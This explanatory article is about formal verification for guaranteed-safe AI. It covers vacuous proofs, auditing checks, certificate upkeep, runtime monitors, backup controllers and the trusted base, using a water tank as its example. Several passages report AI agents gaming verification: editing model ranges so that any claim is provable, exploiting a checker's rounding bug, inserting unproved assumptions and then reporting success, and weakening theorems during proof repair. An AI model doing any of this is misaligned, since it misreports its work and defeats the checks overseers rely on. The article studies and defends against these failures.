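A mistake in the ranges can also leave the model set empty. Suppose the tank's engineers switch to a policy that drains earlier. They enter a new range for staying at a normal level, 97% to 100% of hours, but forget to replace the old range of 5% to 8% for rises from normal to high. The lower limits add up to 102%. Probabilities can't total more than 100%, so no model fits both ranges. The claim "every model in the set keeps the overflow risk within 2%" is then true because the set contains no model that could break it, and it would still be true if the limit were 0%.

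A proof of this claim is *vacuous*, meaning it is valid but gives no evidence that the tank is safe. A proof checker will still accept it, because the checker tests only whether each step follows from earlier ones.

### Where empty proofs come from

A proof is often empty because the specification depends on a condition that never arises in the model. Suppose the specification requires the drain to open whenever the level reading passes 90%, but the model's sensor stops at 85%. Every controller then meets the requirement, including one with no connection to the drain. If the real sensor can read higher than 85%, the model is wrong; otherwise, the requirement is useless because nothing will ever trigger it.

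Contradictory assumptions can do more damage, since they affect every requirement at once. Suppose one engineer assumes that the inflow never exceeds 200 litres an hour, and another assumes, from storm records, that it reaches 250 litres an hour every evening. In ordinary logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so a prover can show both that the tank never overflows and that it overflows every hour.

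Sometimes only part of the model is affected. If the second engineer assumes instead that the inflow reaches 250 litres an hour in every storm, the two assumptions are consistent, but together they imply that storms never happen. A prover can then prove any claim about what happens in a storm, although its proofs about dry days are still informative.

A proof may also be empty because its conclusion is true of every policy. If someone enters 0 to 1 as the permissible set, for example, every policy passes, even one about which the verifier has established nothing. Real cases are usually harder to spot. A requirement may refer to a condition called "safe level" that is defined in another file as "true".

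A specification can also be wrong without being empty, for example if it limits the level only at the end of the day. Checks for emptiness will usually miss this error.

### Replacing a part with its worst case

In 1997, Ilan Beer and colleagues at IBM reported that typically 20% of formulas passed vacuously in the first verification runs on a new hardware design. These passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the formula or the assumptions about the environment. Their test for vacuous passes covered a restricted class of formulas, and Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi extended it to richer ones. *LASA* (Ankireddy, Paria and colleagues, 2025) restates the main theorems.

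To check whether a pass is vacuous, the engineer replaces one part of the formula with "true" or "false", whichever makes the formula harder to satisfy, and runs the verifier again. If the harder formula still holds, that part had no effect on the result. In the drain requirement, the engineer replaces "the drain opens" with "false", so the requirement now amounts to "the reading never passes 90%". A model whose sensor stops at 85% satisfies this too, so the original pass was vacuous.

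If the model's sensor covers the full range, the harder formula fails, and the verifier gives a counterexample in which the reading passes 90%. The original requirement holds on every run, so the drain must open in this one. This run is called an *interesting witness* because it exercises the requirement. An engineer can read it and judge whether it looks like a real flood.

Testing every part this way takes about as many extra runs of the verifier as the formula has parts. The shortcut can fail if a part occurs more than once. Take the rule "the drain is open in every hour, or it is not open in any hour". If the engineer replaces "open" with "true" in both places, the first half holds. If the engineer replaces it with "false", the second half holds. The rule passes both times, which suggests that the drain's behaviour makes no difference, but a drain that opens only at noon breaks the rule.

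CTL and LTL are two common logics for such requirements. For CTL, deciding whether a repeated part matters is co-NP-complete, so probably no method is always fast. For LTL, deciding whether an interesting witness exists is PSPACE-complete, as is verifying an LTL formula in the first place.

Ben-David, Copty and colleagues note in *Vacuity in practice* that users of verification tools don't consider every vacuous pass a problem, and that some definitions of vacuity make users wait a long time for results of no interest. For example, a rule about a second inlet is vacuous but harmless until someone builds the inlet. Such rules are still worth listing, with the reason each is vacuous, because a reader of the guarantee might otherwise count them as protection.

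### Four checks for the tank

An auditor can apply the same ideas to a whole guaranteed-safe system, starting with the cheapest check.

| Check | On the tank | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Try to prove "false" from the model and its assumptions | For each state, confirm that the lower limits add up to at most 100% and the upper limits to at least 100% | Assumptions that rule out storms, a condition that never arises, or a trivial conclusion |
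| Ask for a witness to each requirement | A run in which the reading passes 90% and the drain opens | A trivial conclusion, since any run is a witness to it |
| Submit a deliberately unsafe controller | A controller that never runs the pump or opens the drain | One empty requirement among several, if another requirement rejects the controller |
| Change the specification and verify again | A limit of 1% instead of 2% | Faults unlike any change that the auditor tried |

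#### Looking for contradictions

Failing to prove "false" from the assumptions is weak evidence that they are consistent, because the prover may have run out of time. It is much better for the AI to submit one model from the set, such as the tank's original table of hourly probabilities, and for a simple program to confirm that it meets every assumption. If it does, the assumptions can't contradict each other.

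If a proof already exists, it can also be used to look for a contradiction in its assumptions. *Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026) describes a system that translates a reference work on mathematical functions into the proof language Lean. One of the system's tests replaces the statement being proved with an undefined one, then runs the proof again. If the proof still passes, it would prove any statement, most likely because its assumptions contradict each other.

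They added this test because of a theorem about the Fresnel integral, a function used in optics. The theorem concerns the integral's zeros (the points where it equals zero) in one quarter of the complex plane. The reference work orders them by distance from the origin, but the AI's version assumed a list that starts with the leftmost zero and runs to the right. No such list exists, because there is always another zero further left. Far from the origin, the zeros lie close to the horizontal axis, and by symmetry each has a mirror image close to the vertical axis. The proof was therefore empty, yet every language model that compared the theorem with its source rated it faithful.

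The tests also raise many false alarms. On three outside collections of formal statements, they flagged 39 statements, 21 of them wrongly. Sound statements can look empty when they are true by definition or have routine proofs. Two of the collections had no finished proofs, so only a simpler test for trivially easy statements could run on them. The replacement test can also miss an empty proof that rearranges the goal before using the contradiction, because the rearranging step fails on an undefined statement.

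#### Finding witnesses

The witness for a risk limit should be a run of the model in which the danger occurs. For the tank, one such run goes from normal to high to overflow, which has a probability of 0.05 × 0.01, or 0.05%, under policy A. If no controller could cause an overflow in the model, the 2% limit would be vacuous because every controller would satisfy it.

Asking for witnesses also exposes conditions that no input can meet. *KaPilot* (2026) describes a system in which language models write specifications for low-level Rust code. A specification can include an annotation that limits when other code may call a function. If that limit is "false", the function passes because no call is permitted. The verifier, Kani, can detect this problem because it checks whether execution can reach each such annotation.

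Moon and Varshney found a subtler case when language models wrote the specifications for their containment proofs. They tested each specification in two ways, by removing the essential content of its proof and, separately, by planting a plausible error. Verification had to fail both times, and it did for every specification. Yet one safety rule applied to a record that the modelled program never filled in, so the rule held trivially because the record was empty. They conclude that a further check should confirm that every safety rule has something to apply to in at least one reachable state.

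#### Trying an unsafe controller

Submitting an unsafe controller is the most general of the four checks, because the controller would pass if the model set were empty, the assumptions contradictory, the condition unreachable or the conclusion trivial. The auditor should submit one for each requirement and ask for a counterexample or a proof that the risk is above 2%, since a rejection alone may mean only that the prover couldn't find a proof.

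*Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) gives an example from programs that decide whether an AI agent has finished its task. These programs use ordinary checks rather than proofs, but the checks can be empty in the same way. One task was to repair a set of accounts. The check required debits to equal credits and every transaction to have a category. An agent that deleted all the transactions would have passed, because an empty ledger meets both requirements. The agent's instructions forbade deleting rows, but the check did not enforce this.

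#### Mutating the specification

*Mutation* means deliberately changing something to check whether the verification result changes. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* explains the link with vacuity: if a system still satisfies the changed specification, some part of the original specification played no role. For policy A, verification should fail if the limit is lowered from 2% to 1%, because the exact risk is 1.19%. It should also fail if the period is extended from 24 hours to 240, because the risk over that period is about 12%. If either changed version passes, something is wrong with the model, the specification or the verifier.

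The auditor can also mutate the controller instead of the specification. *MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) does this for programs written in Dafny. If a program with a planted fault still verifies, its specification may be too weak. Some planted changes are harmless, so a person may have to look at each case.

The result depends heavily on which mutations the auditor tries. Bhardwaj and colleagues repaired their checks until none of 171 damaged files passed, but all three mutations they used destroyed a file's whole content. They then froze the checks and tried new mutations that kept headings, field names and function names but removed what was under them. Of 60 files damaged this way, 14 passed (23%, with a 95% interval of 14% to 35%). Catching every mutation that guided the repairs is therefore weak evidence that the checks will catch other faults.

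Labelling the mutations also takes care. The new set at first seemed to produce 21 wrong passes out of 67, but seven of those 21 files still met their requirements. For example, one requirement was that tests contain no fixed delays, and deleting a test's body also deletes its delays.

### How common empty checks are

The 1997 figure of 20% comes from formulas that people wrote for hardware. Ankireddy and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models also often produced vacuous hardware requirements, and that none of the eleven earlier AI tools in their comparison checked for vacuity.

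Bhardwaj and colleagues found 47 defects in the checks for 57 kinds of task, all of which had passed review. In 34 cases, a check accepted bad work, including 14 where it still did so after a partial fix. Another 11 defects reported a rejection as a failure to run, and two rejected good work, so the breakdown doesn't support their description of all 47 as vacuous.

They also searched their own software's 2,811 tests and found that 14 (0.5%) were vacuous. Three of these were security tests. One required that no tool accept a file path, and it passed even when there were no tools. An author had written one of the 14 on a day spent fixing this kind of fault.

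Much higher figures come from Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, who split the word "verified" into three questions:

1. Does the verifier accept the proof?
2. Does the proof refer to the separately written specification?
3. Does that specification capture what the user wanted?

One study used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce an existing method for generating verified Python programs, with ten attempts at each of 164 standard programming problems. The Dafny verifier accepted 99.1% of the attempts. But 94.7% of the accepted programs had no *postcondition*, a statement of what a program's result must satisfy, and only 1.9% had one that referred to the separate specification. On two other sets of problems, 2.7% and 2.3% of the accepted programs had a postcondition that referred to the specification.

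Without a postcondition, Dafny proves little more than that the code is well formed and will finish. Most of the programs worked, and 92.6% of attempts passed the basic tests, but the proofs were almost no evidence of this.

The method itself is a plausible cause, because its example prompt has no postcondition and puts the expected results in test statements, which Dafny assumes instead of proving. Vempaty and colleagues did not test whether a different prompt would fix the problem, so the figures are better evidence about this method than about the model's ability.

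The proofs outside the 1.9% aren't necessarily vacuous, because a postcondition can be meaningful without referring to the separate specification. A postcondition that does refer to it can still be vacuous if the condition it points to is always true. The share of proofs with no postcondition at all is clearer evidence of vacuity.

Vempaty and colleagues' method rejects any proof that doesn't refer to the specification. On two sets of Rust problems, 124 of 1,080 fully verified attempts (11.5%) and 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) still failed hidden tests. Weak specifications are one possible reason. The researchers give the example of a specification for finding the largest number in a list that requires only a non-negative result. A program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 would meet it. Errors in translation or in the tests themselves could also explain some of the failures.

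### When the AI also writes the model

If people fix the model and the specification before the AI looks for a proof, the AI has to prove what they asked for. An AI that can edit either one could produce an empty proof instead. For example, policy A fails the 2% limit under the wide ranges from the previous section, but an AI that could edit the ranges could make it pass by changing only one number. The chance of a rise from normal to high is at least 3%, so raising the lower limit for staying normal to 98% would leave the set empty.

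Even without any intent to deceive, a process that keeps trying edits until the checker accepts will tend to find such changes, because they make every claim provable. A more skilled prover may make the problem harder to notice, since it can exploit contradictions as obscure as the one about the Fresnel zeros.

Moon and Varshney reduced the risk by hiding the program's code from the AI step that wrote the safety property. An AI that sees the code may write a property that just describes what the program already does. Hiding the code also helped with the unfilled record, which the AI that could see the code left blank. The AI that couldn't see it used a substitute field and produced a rule with content. They made only four runs, so this is an early result.

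Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that if the same model writes both the work and the program that checks it, the two may contain related errors even when neither can alter the other.

For the tank, the team could lock the ranges and the 2% limit before the search for a proof begins. Someone else could choose the unsafe controllers and the mutations, and keep them from the AI until it has submitted its proof. The AI can supply the example model and the witnesses, because a short program can check them. The team has to repeat the checks whenever the model changes. If an engineer replaces the modelled sensor with one that reads no higher than 85%, the drain requirement will still pass, but it will no longer have a witness.

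## Keeping a certificate valid as the model changes

The tank's model will change many times while the tank is in use, because measurements accumulate, the pump wears, and someone may add a second inlet. A certificate is evidence about only one version of the model, one version of the specification and one policy. When any of them changes, the team has to find out whether the old certificate still applies and decide what should run the pump in the meantime.

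### Which changes matter

A worst-case proof covers every model in the set, so it also covers every model in a smaller set. If the team learns that a rise from normal to high is rarer than it had assumed and narrows the ranges to match, the old certificate remains valid as long as at least one model is left in the set. Widening the ranges adds models that the proof didn't cover.

| Change | Effect on the old certificate | Example under policy B |
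|---|---|---|
| Narrower ranges | It stays valid. | Rises in at most 2.5% of hours instead of 3% |
| Wider ranges | The checker has to test it again. | Overflows after up to 2.2% of high hours instead of 2% |
| Looser limit | It stays valid. | 3% a day instead of 2% |
| Stricter limit | It survives only if its bound is low enough. | A limit of 1.5%, just below the bound of 1.53% |
| Retrained policy | The checker has to test it against the new policy's probabilities. | A version that drains the tank later |
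| New variable or concept | The team has to restate the claim first. | A record of how worn the pump is |

Adding pump wear doubles the number of states, and the old certificate has no score for "high, with a worn pump". The team can try giving that state the same score as "high". This works if the worn pump's probabilities stay within the old ranges, because the old model is then an over-approximation of the new one. Otherwise that state needs its own score.

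The first row doesn't apply to guarantees that average over models, which can fail even when the set of models shrinks. In the earlier example, a model with a blocked drain had a 5% weight and the average risk was 1.7%. If new evidence rules out safe models holding half of the other 95%, the blocked drain's weight rises to 9.5% and the average risk to 2.8%, so the policy no longer passes.

### Policy B after a second batch of data

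Policy B is the early-draining policy that passed under the wide ranges. Its certificate assumes that at most 2% of high hours end in an overflow, a figure based on 10 overflows in 1,000 high hours plus a small margin. A second batch brings the total to 30 overflows in 2,000 high hours. The 95% interval is now about 1.0% to 2.1%, so the team raises the assumed limit from 2.0% to 2.2%.

The checker retests the old certificate, with B(H) = 1/47 and c = 0.03/47. Nothing has changed in state N. From H, the expected next score is now 0.022 + 0.09 × 1/47 = 0.0239, which is above the certificate's limit of 1/47 + 0.03/47 = 0.0219, so the certificate fails.

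Policy B is still good enough, so the team only has to replace the certificate. Solving the same two equations with the new figure gives B(H) = 11/470 and c = 0.33/470, and the bound after 24 hours is 1.69%.

The AI could have avoided even that. The first certificate proved a bound of 1.53% when the specification required only 2%, and this unused difference, the *slack*, did not protect the proof against a change in the ranges. If the AI had instead submitted B(H) = 1/36 and c = 1/1200, the bound would have been exactly 2%. The check from H would then have held for any overflow chance up to 1/36 + 1/1200 − 0.09/36, or 2.6%, so the second batch would not have invalidated the certificate.

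The score for H determines which errors the slack covers. With c fixed at 1/1200, the certificate holds up to these limits, rounded down:

| B(H) | Chance of a rise from normal to high | Chance of an overflow from high |
|---|---|---|
| 1/47 | 3.9% | 2.0% |
| 1/40 | 3.3% | 2.3% |
| 1/36 | 3.0% | 2.6% |

A prover that searches for the lowest possible bound will usually produce a fragile certificate. The team would do better to prove only the bound that the specification needs and use the slack to widen the range for whichever figure it trusts least. But burst pipes and sensor errors have to fit within the same 2%, and a certificate that uses all of it leaves no room for them. Since checking takes little compute, the team can keep two certificates for one policy. The tight one shows how much room is left while the original ranges hold, and the loose one shows that the tank still meets its limit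 if those ranges turn out to be too narrow.

The new data could also mean that the overflow rate is rising, since the first batch had 10 overflows and the second had 20. If the rate were constant, a split at least that uneven would happen about one time in ten, so the difference may be chance. But if the pump is wearing out, pooling the batches understates the present risk. The second batch alone gives an interval of 1.2% to 3.1%, and at 3.1% policy B's bound is 2.4%. The team should inspect the pump before relying on the pooled figure.

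### Looking at the data more than once

An ordinary 95% interval is reliable only if the team fixes the number of observations beforehand. The tank's team has now looked at its data twice. With two equally spaced looks at growing data, the chance that at least one interval misses the true rate is about 8% instead of 5%, and with ten looks it is about 19%. The problem gets worse if the team keeps collecting data until the upper limit drops below the figure it needs, because the team will then tend to stop when chance has made the rate look lower than it is.

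Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) show in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* that, given unlimited data and ordinary confidence intervals that shrink at the usual rate, some stopping rules will with probability one return an interval that excludes the true value. They also found that six of seven earlier methods for verifying a model while learning it reused the full confidence level each time they checked the data, which invalidated the methods' correctness proofs.

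A *confidence sequence* solves the problem. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, define it as a series of intervals CI₁, CI₂, … for an unknown quantity θ such that

P(θ is in CI_t for every t) ≥ 1 − α

θ can also change over time. With an ordinary interval, the guarantee holds for each t separately. Here "every t" is inside the probability, so with α = 5% there is at most a 5% chance that any of the intervals is ever wrong, and the team can look as often as it likes and stop at any time.

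One way to build such a sequence uses play-money bets, as in the runtime monitor described earlier. For each possible overflow rate, an imaginary gambler bets at fair odds that the rate is wrong. At any moment, the interval contains the rates whose gamblers have less than 20 units, the monitor's alarm threshold.

If the bets favour rates around 1%, the tank's 30 overflows in 2,000 hours give an interval of about 0.8% to 2.5%, compared with 1.0% to 2.1% for the ordinary method. At 2.5%, policy B's bound is 1.91%, so it still passes. Howard and colleagues report that the interval can stay less than twice as wide as the ordinary one over a very wide range of sample sizes. Careful statistics can also reduce the total amount of data needed. Kueffner and colleagues' tool needed on average one-fiftieth as many samples as the previous best method, though part of the gain came from a better algorithm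 for choosing what to sample.

If the overflow rate itself changes, old observations can mislead the team even if it combines them carefully. *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Parker and colleagues, 2022) describes a learner that updates its ranges as data arrive and can produce a robust policy at any moment. In its simplest form, each new limit of a range is a weighted average of the old limit and the observed rate. If the tank's old range of 0.4% to 2% counts as much as 1,000 hours of data, the second batch changes it to 1.2% to 2.0%. The learner can also widen a range when new data conflict with it, and it adapts faster if the weight given to past data is capped. In one experiment, the researchers swapped the environment's probabilities partway through, and this was the only method they tested that found the best policy both before and after the swap.

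With these ranges, policy B's old certificate would still be valid. But Schnitzer and colleagues point out that such ranges are not guaranteed to contain the true model. It is reasonable to use them to find a policy that works well, while the certificate should be based on ranges with a stated confidence.

### Repairing a proof without changing the question

Replacing the tank's certificate took a little algebra, but a proof about a large program may run to many thousands of lines, and a trivial change can break it. In an example from *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of proof engineering, editing a theorem breaks its proof because the proof assistant now calls an assumption H1 instead of H0. *Proof repair* is the automatic updating of proofs after a program or specification changes. *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?* (2026) found that many AI-written proofs broken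 by restructuring a program needed only one of three standard edits. The experiment did not cover deeper changes, such as a new algorithm.

Writing a proof with symbols instead of numbers avoids some repairs. In the stop-line example, the car's brakes provided 5 m/s² and the invariant was d ≥ v²/10. With braking power B, the invariant becomes d ≥ v²/(2B), and one proof covers every positive value of B. If the measured figure is 4 m/s², the engineers substitute it in the model, the controller and the proof together. At 20 m/s, the car may then accelerate only if it is at least 81.5 metres from the line, up from 69.4 metres. Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, call this a *verification-preserving model update*. They describe several others, including one that adds a disturbance to the equations and adjusts the controller and proof to match.

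An AI that repairs proofs may also change what they prove. In *Contract-Aware Rescue of a Drifted Isabelle Development*, Woodcock, Leite and colleagues (2026) describe using ChatGPT to suggest ways to finish ten unfinished proofs in a project involving two connected water tanks. The project, written in the proof assistant Isabelle, grew from nine files to sixteen, and Isabelle accepted all sixteen without gaps or added axioms.

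The researchers later compared the result with their original outline and found that 16 of its 100 named statements and definitions had changed in substance. Some changes were necessary, such as defining a term the outline had left open, but others weakened the claims. For example, the original safety rule required each tank's level to stay below capacity, while the new one also allowed a tank to be exactly full. The main theorem was supposed to prove four requirements. The new version proved only the one about overflow and assumed the other three, but it kept a name that suggested a complete result.

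Their remedy is an *edit contract*, which lists what a repair may change. A separate program compares the repository before and after the repair, which counts only if Isabelle accepts it and the changes stay within the contract. In one test, someone replaced a theorem with a trivial statement. Isabelle accepted the new version, but the contract checker rejected it. The team completed all ten proofs in the original nine files under these contracts. They still have to prove that every run of the modelled plant and controller satisfies the definition that the final theorem relies on.

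This is a single project, and its researchers judged for themselves which changes were material. A contract also can't show that a permitted change is correct. For the tank, a contract could let an AI replace a certificate's scores but not the ranges or the 2% limit, so a human would have to decide whether to widen a range.

### A database that checks proofs

When many people and AI agents edit one model, someone has to track which certificates each edit affects. ARIA plans to build this tracking into the database that stores the model. In the design Ammann describes, the database can require a proof with a write and check it before accepting the write. It checks incrementally, so it doesn't have to recheck everything when a fact is added. It also stores certificates beside the models they certify, along with counterexamples from failed attempts.

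A proof-aware database could catch conflicts that ordinary version control misses. Suppose one engineer increases the upper limit for rises from 3% to 3.8%, and another increases the limit for overflows from 2% to 2.2%. Policy B passes after either change alone, with bounds of 1.92% and 1.69%, but fails with both, when the bound is 2.12%. Because the engineers edited different lines, a text-based tool would merge their work without reporting a conflict. A proof-aware database would find no valid certificate for the merged model and could identify the limit that it breaks. As of May 2026, such a database was only a list of design goals.

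### Monitors derived from the proof

All these revisions begin with detecting that the model is wrong. During operation, a *runtime monitor* does this by comparing observations with the model. Zou gives the example of a self-driving car that engineers validated for certain visibility and road conditions. The car then has to keep checking that those conditions hold as it drives.

It is easy to write a monitor that checks the wrong thing. ModelPlex, a method built into the theorem prover KeYmaera X, derives the monitor from the verified model and proves that passing it is enough for the safety proof to apply. Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, describes two kinds:

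- A *controller monitor* tests each proposed action before it takes effect. For the car with 5 m/s² brakes, it permits acceleration only when the car could still stop afterwards. If the AI's proposal fails the test, a safe fallback action replaces it.
- A *model monitor* tests whether the new measurements could have followed from the old ones. If the car brakes for a second and its speed falls by less than 5 m/s, the model is wrong.

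Platzer illustrates the second kind with a verified model of a bouncing ball that loses no speed when it hits the ground. The proof is correct for that model, but the monitor derived from it requires height and speed to trade off exactly, and any real ball violates this requirement by bouncing back lower. A 2018 extension of ModelPlex covers systems whose sensors give only partial information.

The same monitors let a system learn safely when engineers can't decide between several models. Fulton and Platzer have the controller take only actions that every remaining model permits, and drop a model once an observation contradicts it. A car whose brakes might provide 4 or 5 m/s² would start with the stricter rule, which assumes 4, then brake once while far from the line and relax the rule if it measures 5. In simulated cruise control, this method had 204 fewer crashes than an earlier one over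 1,000 training episodes. The safety theorem holds only if one of the original models is accurate, so it would not cover brakes that provide 2 m/s² on ice.

The tank's monitor can't react as quickly as the car's because it needs many hours of evidence about probabilities. The tank may run on a wrong model until the monitor raises the alarm.

### Backup controllers

An alarm is useful only if there is a safe way to respond to it. Switching off the pump would let the tank fill, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that disabling the controller of a moving car would also be dangerous. They want every such system to have a trustworthy *backup controller* that brings it to a safe state.

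The backup has to be able to succeed from whatever state the system is in when the monitor raises the alarm. In the earlier case, a car is doing 20 m/s with 40 metres left, and its brakes provide only 4 m/s² on a wet road. After one second of braking, its speed is 16 m/s instead of the expected 15, and the monitor raises the alarm. The car now has 22 metres left and needs 32 to stop. The monitor worked correctly, but the backup can't prevent the collision because it can only keep braking on the same wet road.

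The backup failed because it relied on the same wrong assumption as the main controller. In their own self-driving example, Dalrymple and colleagues give the backup a separate world model with weaker assumptions and a shorter specification that covers only core safety. For this car, the backup might assume braking of 4 m/s². The main controller then has to keep d ≥ v²/8 at all times, which means at least 50 metres at 20 m/s, so the car loses some speed on dry days. Ammann therefore wants engineers to certify the main controller, monitor and backup as one system.

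Shared parts cause the same problem as shared assumptions. Suppose the tank needs its backup on 1% of days. If the backup fails one time in 50, independently of what caused the alarm, it adds an overflow risk of 0.02% a day. But if half of the alarms come from a blocked outlet and the backup drains through the same outlet, the added risk could reach 0.5% a day, more than the 0.31% that the new certificate for policy B leaves. A separate drain or a valve that shuts off the inlet would help more than a better control program.

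### Certificates that expire

A team can also limit how long it relies on any one proof. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying an AI system for a fixed period, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again. A shorter period also makes verification easier, because the proof has to cover less time.

The tank's certificate already works this way, since its bound covers 24 hours from a normal level. At midnight the checker can renew it if the level is normal. If the level is high, the new certificate's bound is about 4%, so the backup has to run the pump until the level drops. Under policy B, this would happen on at most about 3% of nights.

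Nightly renewal does not detect a wrong range, because the checker would accept the same outdated figures every time. The ranges need their own expiry date, based on how fast the tank could change. Suppose pump wear raises the chance of an overflow from high by at most 0.05 percentage points a month. A certificate that is valid only up to the present limit of 2.2% could become invalid immediately, while the one that holds up to 2.6% can be relied on for eight months. Within that time, the team has to measure the tank again or replace the pump.

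## What must still be trusted

Even an up-to-date certificate depends on facts that no proof has established. These facts make up the *trusted base*, which is everything that must be right for a checked proof to mean what people take it to mean. An auditor could list the tank's trusted base like this:

| Item | What has to be true | Evidence that can support it | What the proving AI must not control |
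|---|---|---|---|
| World model | The real chances of a rise or an overflow lie within the ranges. | Counts, conformance tests and a runtime monitor | The ranges, and the choice of data behind them |
| Specification | A 2% limit on state O is what the council wants. | Review by the council, and unsafe controllers that fail verification | The limit, the starting state and the meaning of O |
| Checker and its logic | The checker accepts only valid certificates. | Forged certificates that it rejects, a second checker, or a proof about the checker | The checker's code and settings |
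| Link to the deployed system | The pump runs the policy that the certificate describes. | A digital fingerprint of the policy, compared at every start | The fingerprint, and the loading of new software |
| Sensors and hardware | A reading of "normal" means a normal level, and the pump obeys its signal. | Calibration, and a second sensor of a different type | Calibration settings and the raw log |
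| People who approve changes | They understand what they approve and can refuse it. | A signed record of approvals, and planted errors that reviewers should catch | Approval rights, and ideally the summaries that reviewers read |

The AI may propose changes to any of these items, but someone else has to make them. If the AI controls even one item, that can be enough to defeat the whole arrangement. For example, if it could recalibrate the sensor so that a high level reads as normal, the log would match the world model while water ran onto the road.

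### Why the prover needs no trust

The table leaves out the policy, the certificate and the AI that produced them, because the checker tests whatever the AI submits. Two multiplications are enough to check whether the certificate is valid, even if the AI found it by luck or while trying to flood the road.

This saves people far more reading in larger systems. The formal development of CompCert, a verified compiler, has about 42,000 lines, of which 6,000 are the compiler and 32,000 are the proof that it is correct (Donaldson, 2026). A reader who trusts the proof checker can skip both and concentrate on the other 4,000 or so, which define what programs in each language mean.

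Checking a proof is much easier than finding one because the checker only has to confirm that each step follows from earlier steps by a rule on a fixed list. A checker can be a few hundred lines of code, which is short enough for people to read several times, try to break, and rewrite independently.

### When the checker is wrong

A short checker can still contain a bug. Suppose the tank's checker rounds every figure to two decimal places. The current certificate for policy B has B(H) = 11/470 and an allowance of 0.33/470 an hour. The AI submits the same score with an allowance of 0:

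- From N, the expected next score is 0.0007, which rounds to 0.00. The present score is 0.
- From H, the expected next score is 0.0241, which rounds to 0.02. The present score is 0.0234, which also rounds to 0.02.

The checker finds no rise from either state, so it accepts a bound of 0% for any length of time. Policy A would pass with the same numbers, although it could overflow on about 4% of days under the current ranges. An AI would find this certificate just by searching for the lowest bound. Using exact fractions fixes the bug.

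Real checkers have had more serious faults. Linux lets users load small programs into its kernel, the core of the operating system, if an automatic check finds them safe. An extension called BCF also accepts a proof from the user when the automatic check can't decide. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) reports 13 bugs in BCF's proof checker, which has about 5,000 lines of code. Some of the checker's rules were mathematically wrong, and for some proof steps it accepted the user's conclusion without checking it. An attacker could forge proofs that made the kernel accept arbitrary unsafe programs.

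Keel, which replaces the old checker, comes with a proof that it accepts a certificate only if the safety claim holds. On 1,891 test certificates, it accepted everything the old checker accepted and 16 more valid ones. It rejected the forgeries and ran 1.3 times as fast as the old checker. Keel still depends on other software, including the C compiler and the part of Linux that formulates the safety claim.

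Lean's checker, or kernel, had a run of bugs in 2026. De Moura, who created Lean, writes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that AI agents have become very good at finding such bugs. Breitner adds in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that nobody has yet shown him an AI agent exploiting one without being asked to.

Lean's developers responded by adding more kernels. A user can now run a proof through the official kernel and four others, and if independently written kernels disagree, at least one has a bug (Lean, 2026). One of the four, con-leche, has its own correctness proof, which Claude wrote under Breitner's supervision. The official kernel checked that proof, so a bug in the official kernel could in principle have hidden one in con-leche. Even then, a false theorem would have to get past both kernels. Con-leche checks Lean's main mathematics library, about 2.5 million lines, in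 around 100 seconds. In November, mathematicians used it on an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

Independent checking also has to be feasible on available hardware. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) describes how an ordinary machine ran out of memory while rechecking Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The recheck succeeded on a computer with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. De Moura warns that the present method of using outside kernels won't scale to the largest new proofs.

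### Added axioms and compiled shortcuts

A perfect checker can also accept a proof of a false claim if someone adds an *axiom*, a statement that the checker accepts without proof. With the axiom "the tank never overflows", any policy can be proved safe. Lean can list the axioms behind a theorem, and ordinary proofs need only three standard ones, so an added axiom is easy to detect if someone looks at the list.

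Lean can settle a claim by running compiled code instead of checking every logical step. This is faster, but it adds an axiom and means the compiler must be trusted too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) reports that, for one unusual input, Lean's definition of a text-slicing function gave an empty string while the compiled version gave the whole text. Together, these results implied that an empty string equals a non-empty one, and Lean accepted a few-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem based on that contradiction. The kernel had no bug, and the list of axioms included the one added by running compiled code. Lean's developers fixed the mismatch within five days.

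AI agents sometimes add assumptions without being asked. Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, describes agents that wrote and verified security software in SPARK, a version of the Ada programming language designed for proof. When one agent couldn't prove some of the required claims, it inserted commands that made the verifier assume them, then reported success. Philipp caught this in review and banned it. The agent then marked many pieces of code as exempt from proof, which had much the same effect.

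Philipp relies on written instructions and human review to prevent this. An automatic ban would be too broad, because some code, such as network connection handling, has to be exempt. A program could still list every assumption and exemption, and stop the process until a person has approved each new one. In *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026), which covers proofs about a widely used compression library, agents write and repair proofs and may propose changes to a specification, but a human must approve every change to a model or specification before the agents can use it.

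### From the proof to the machine

Philipp's verifier proved 49,280 claims about the SPARK software. The paper also lists what those proofs take for granted:

- The specification matches the published standard.
- The software doesn't leak secrets through its timing, which Philipp tested but did not prove.
- The source of random numbers and the network code behave as their written contracts require.
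- The compiler translates the program correctly.
- The tools, their dependencies and the test data are sound.

In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026) give a similar list for part of SymCrypt, the main cryptographic library in Windows. They wrote 237,000 lines of Lean about 16,700 lines of Rust. Lean can't read Rust directly, so two programs, Charon and Aeneas, translate it. The trusted base includes both programs, the compiled shortcuts, and the hand-written descriptions of special processor instructions. The researchers also trust that other programs will call the library correctly. They don't have to trust the proofs or intermediate claims, so they could leave most of that work to AI.

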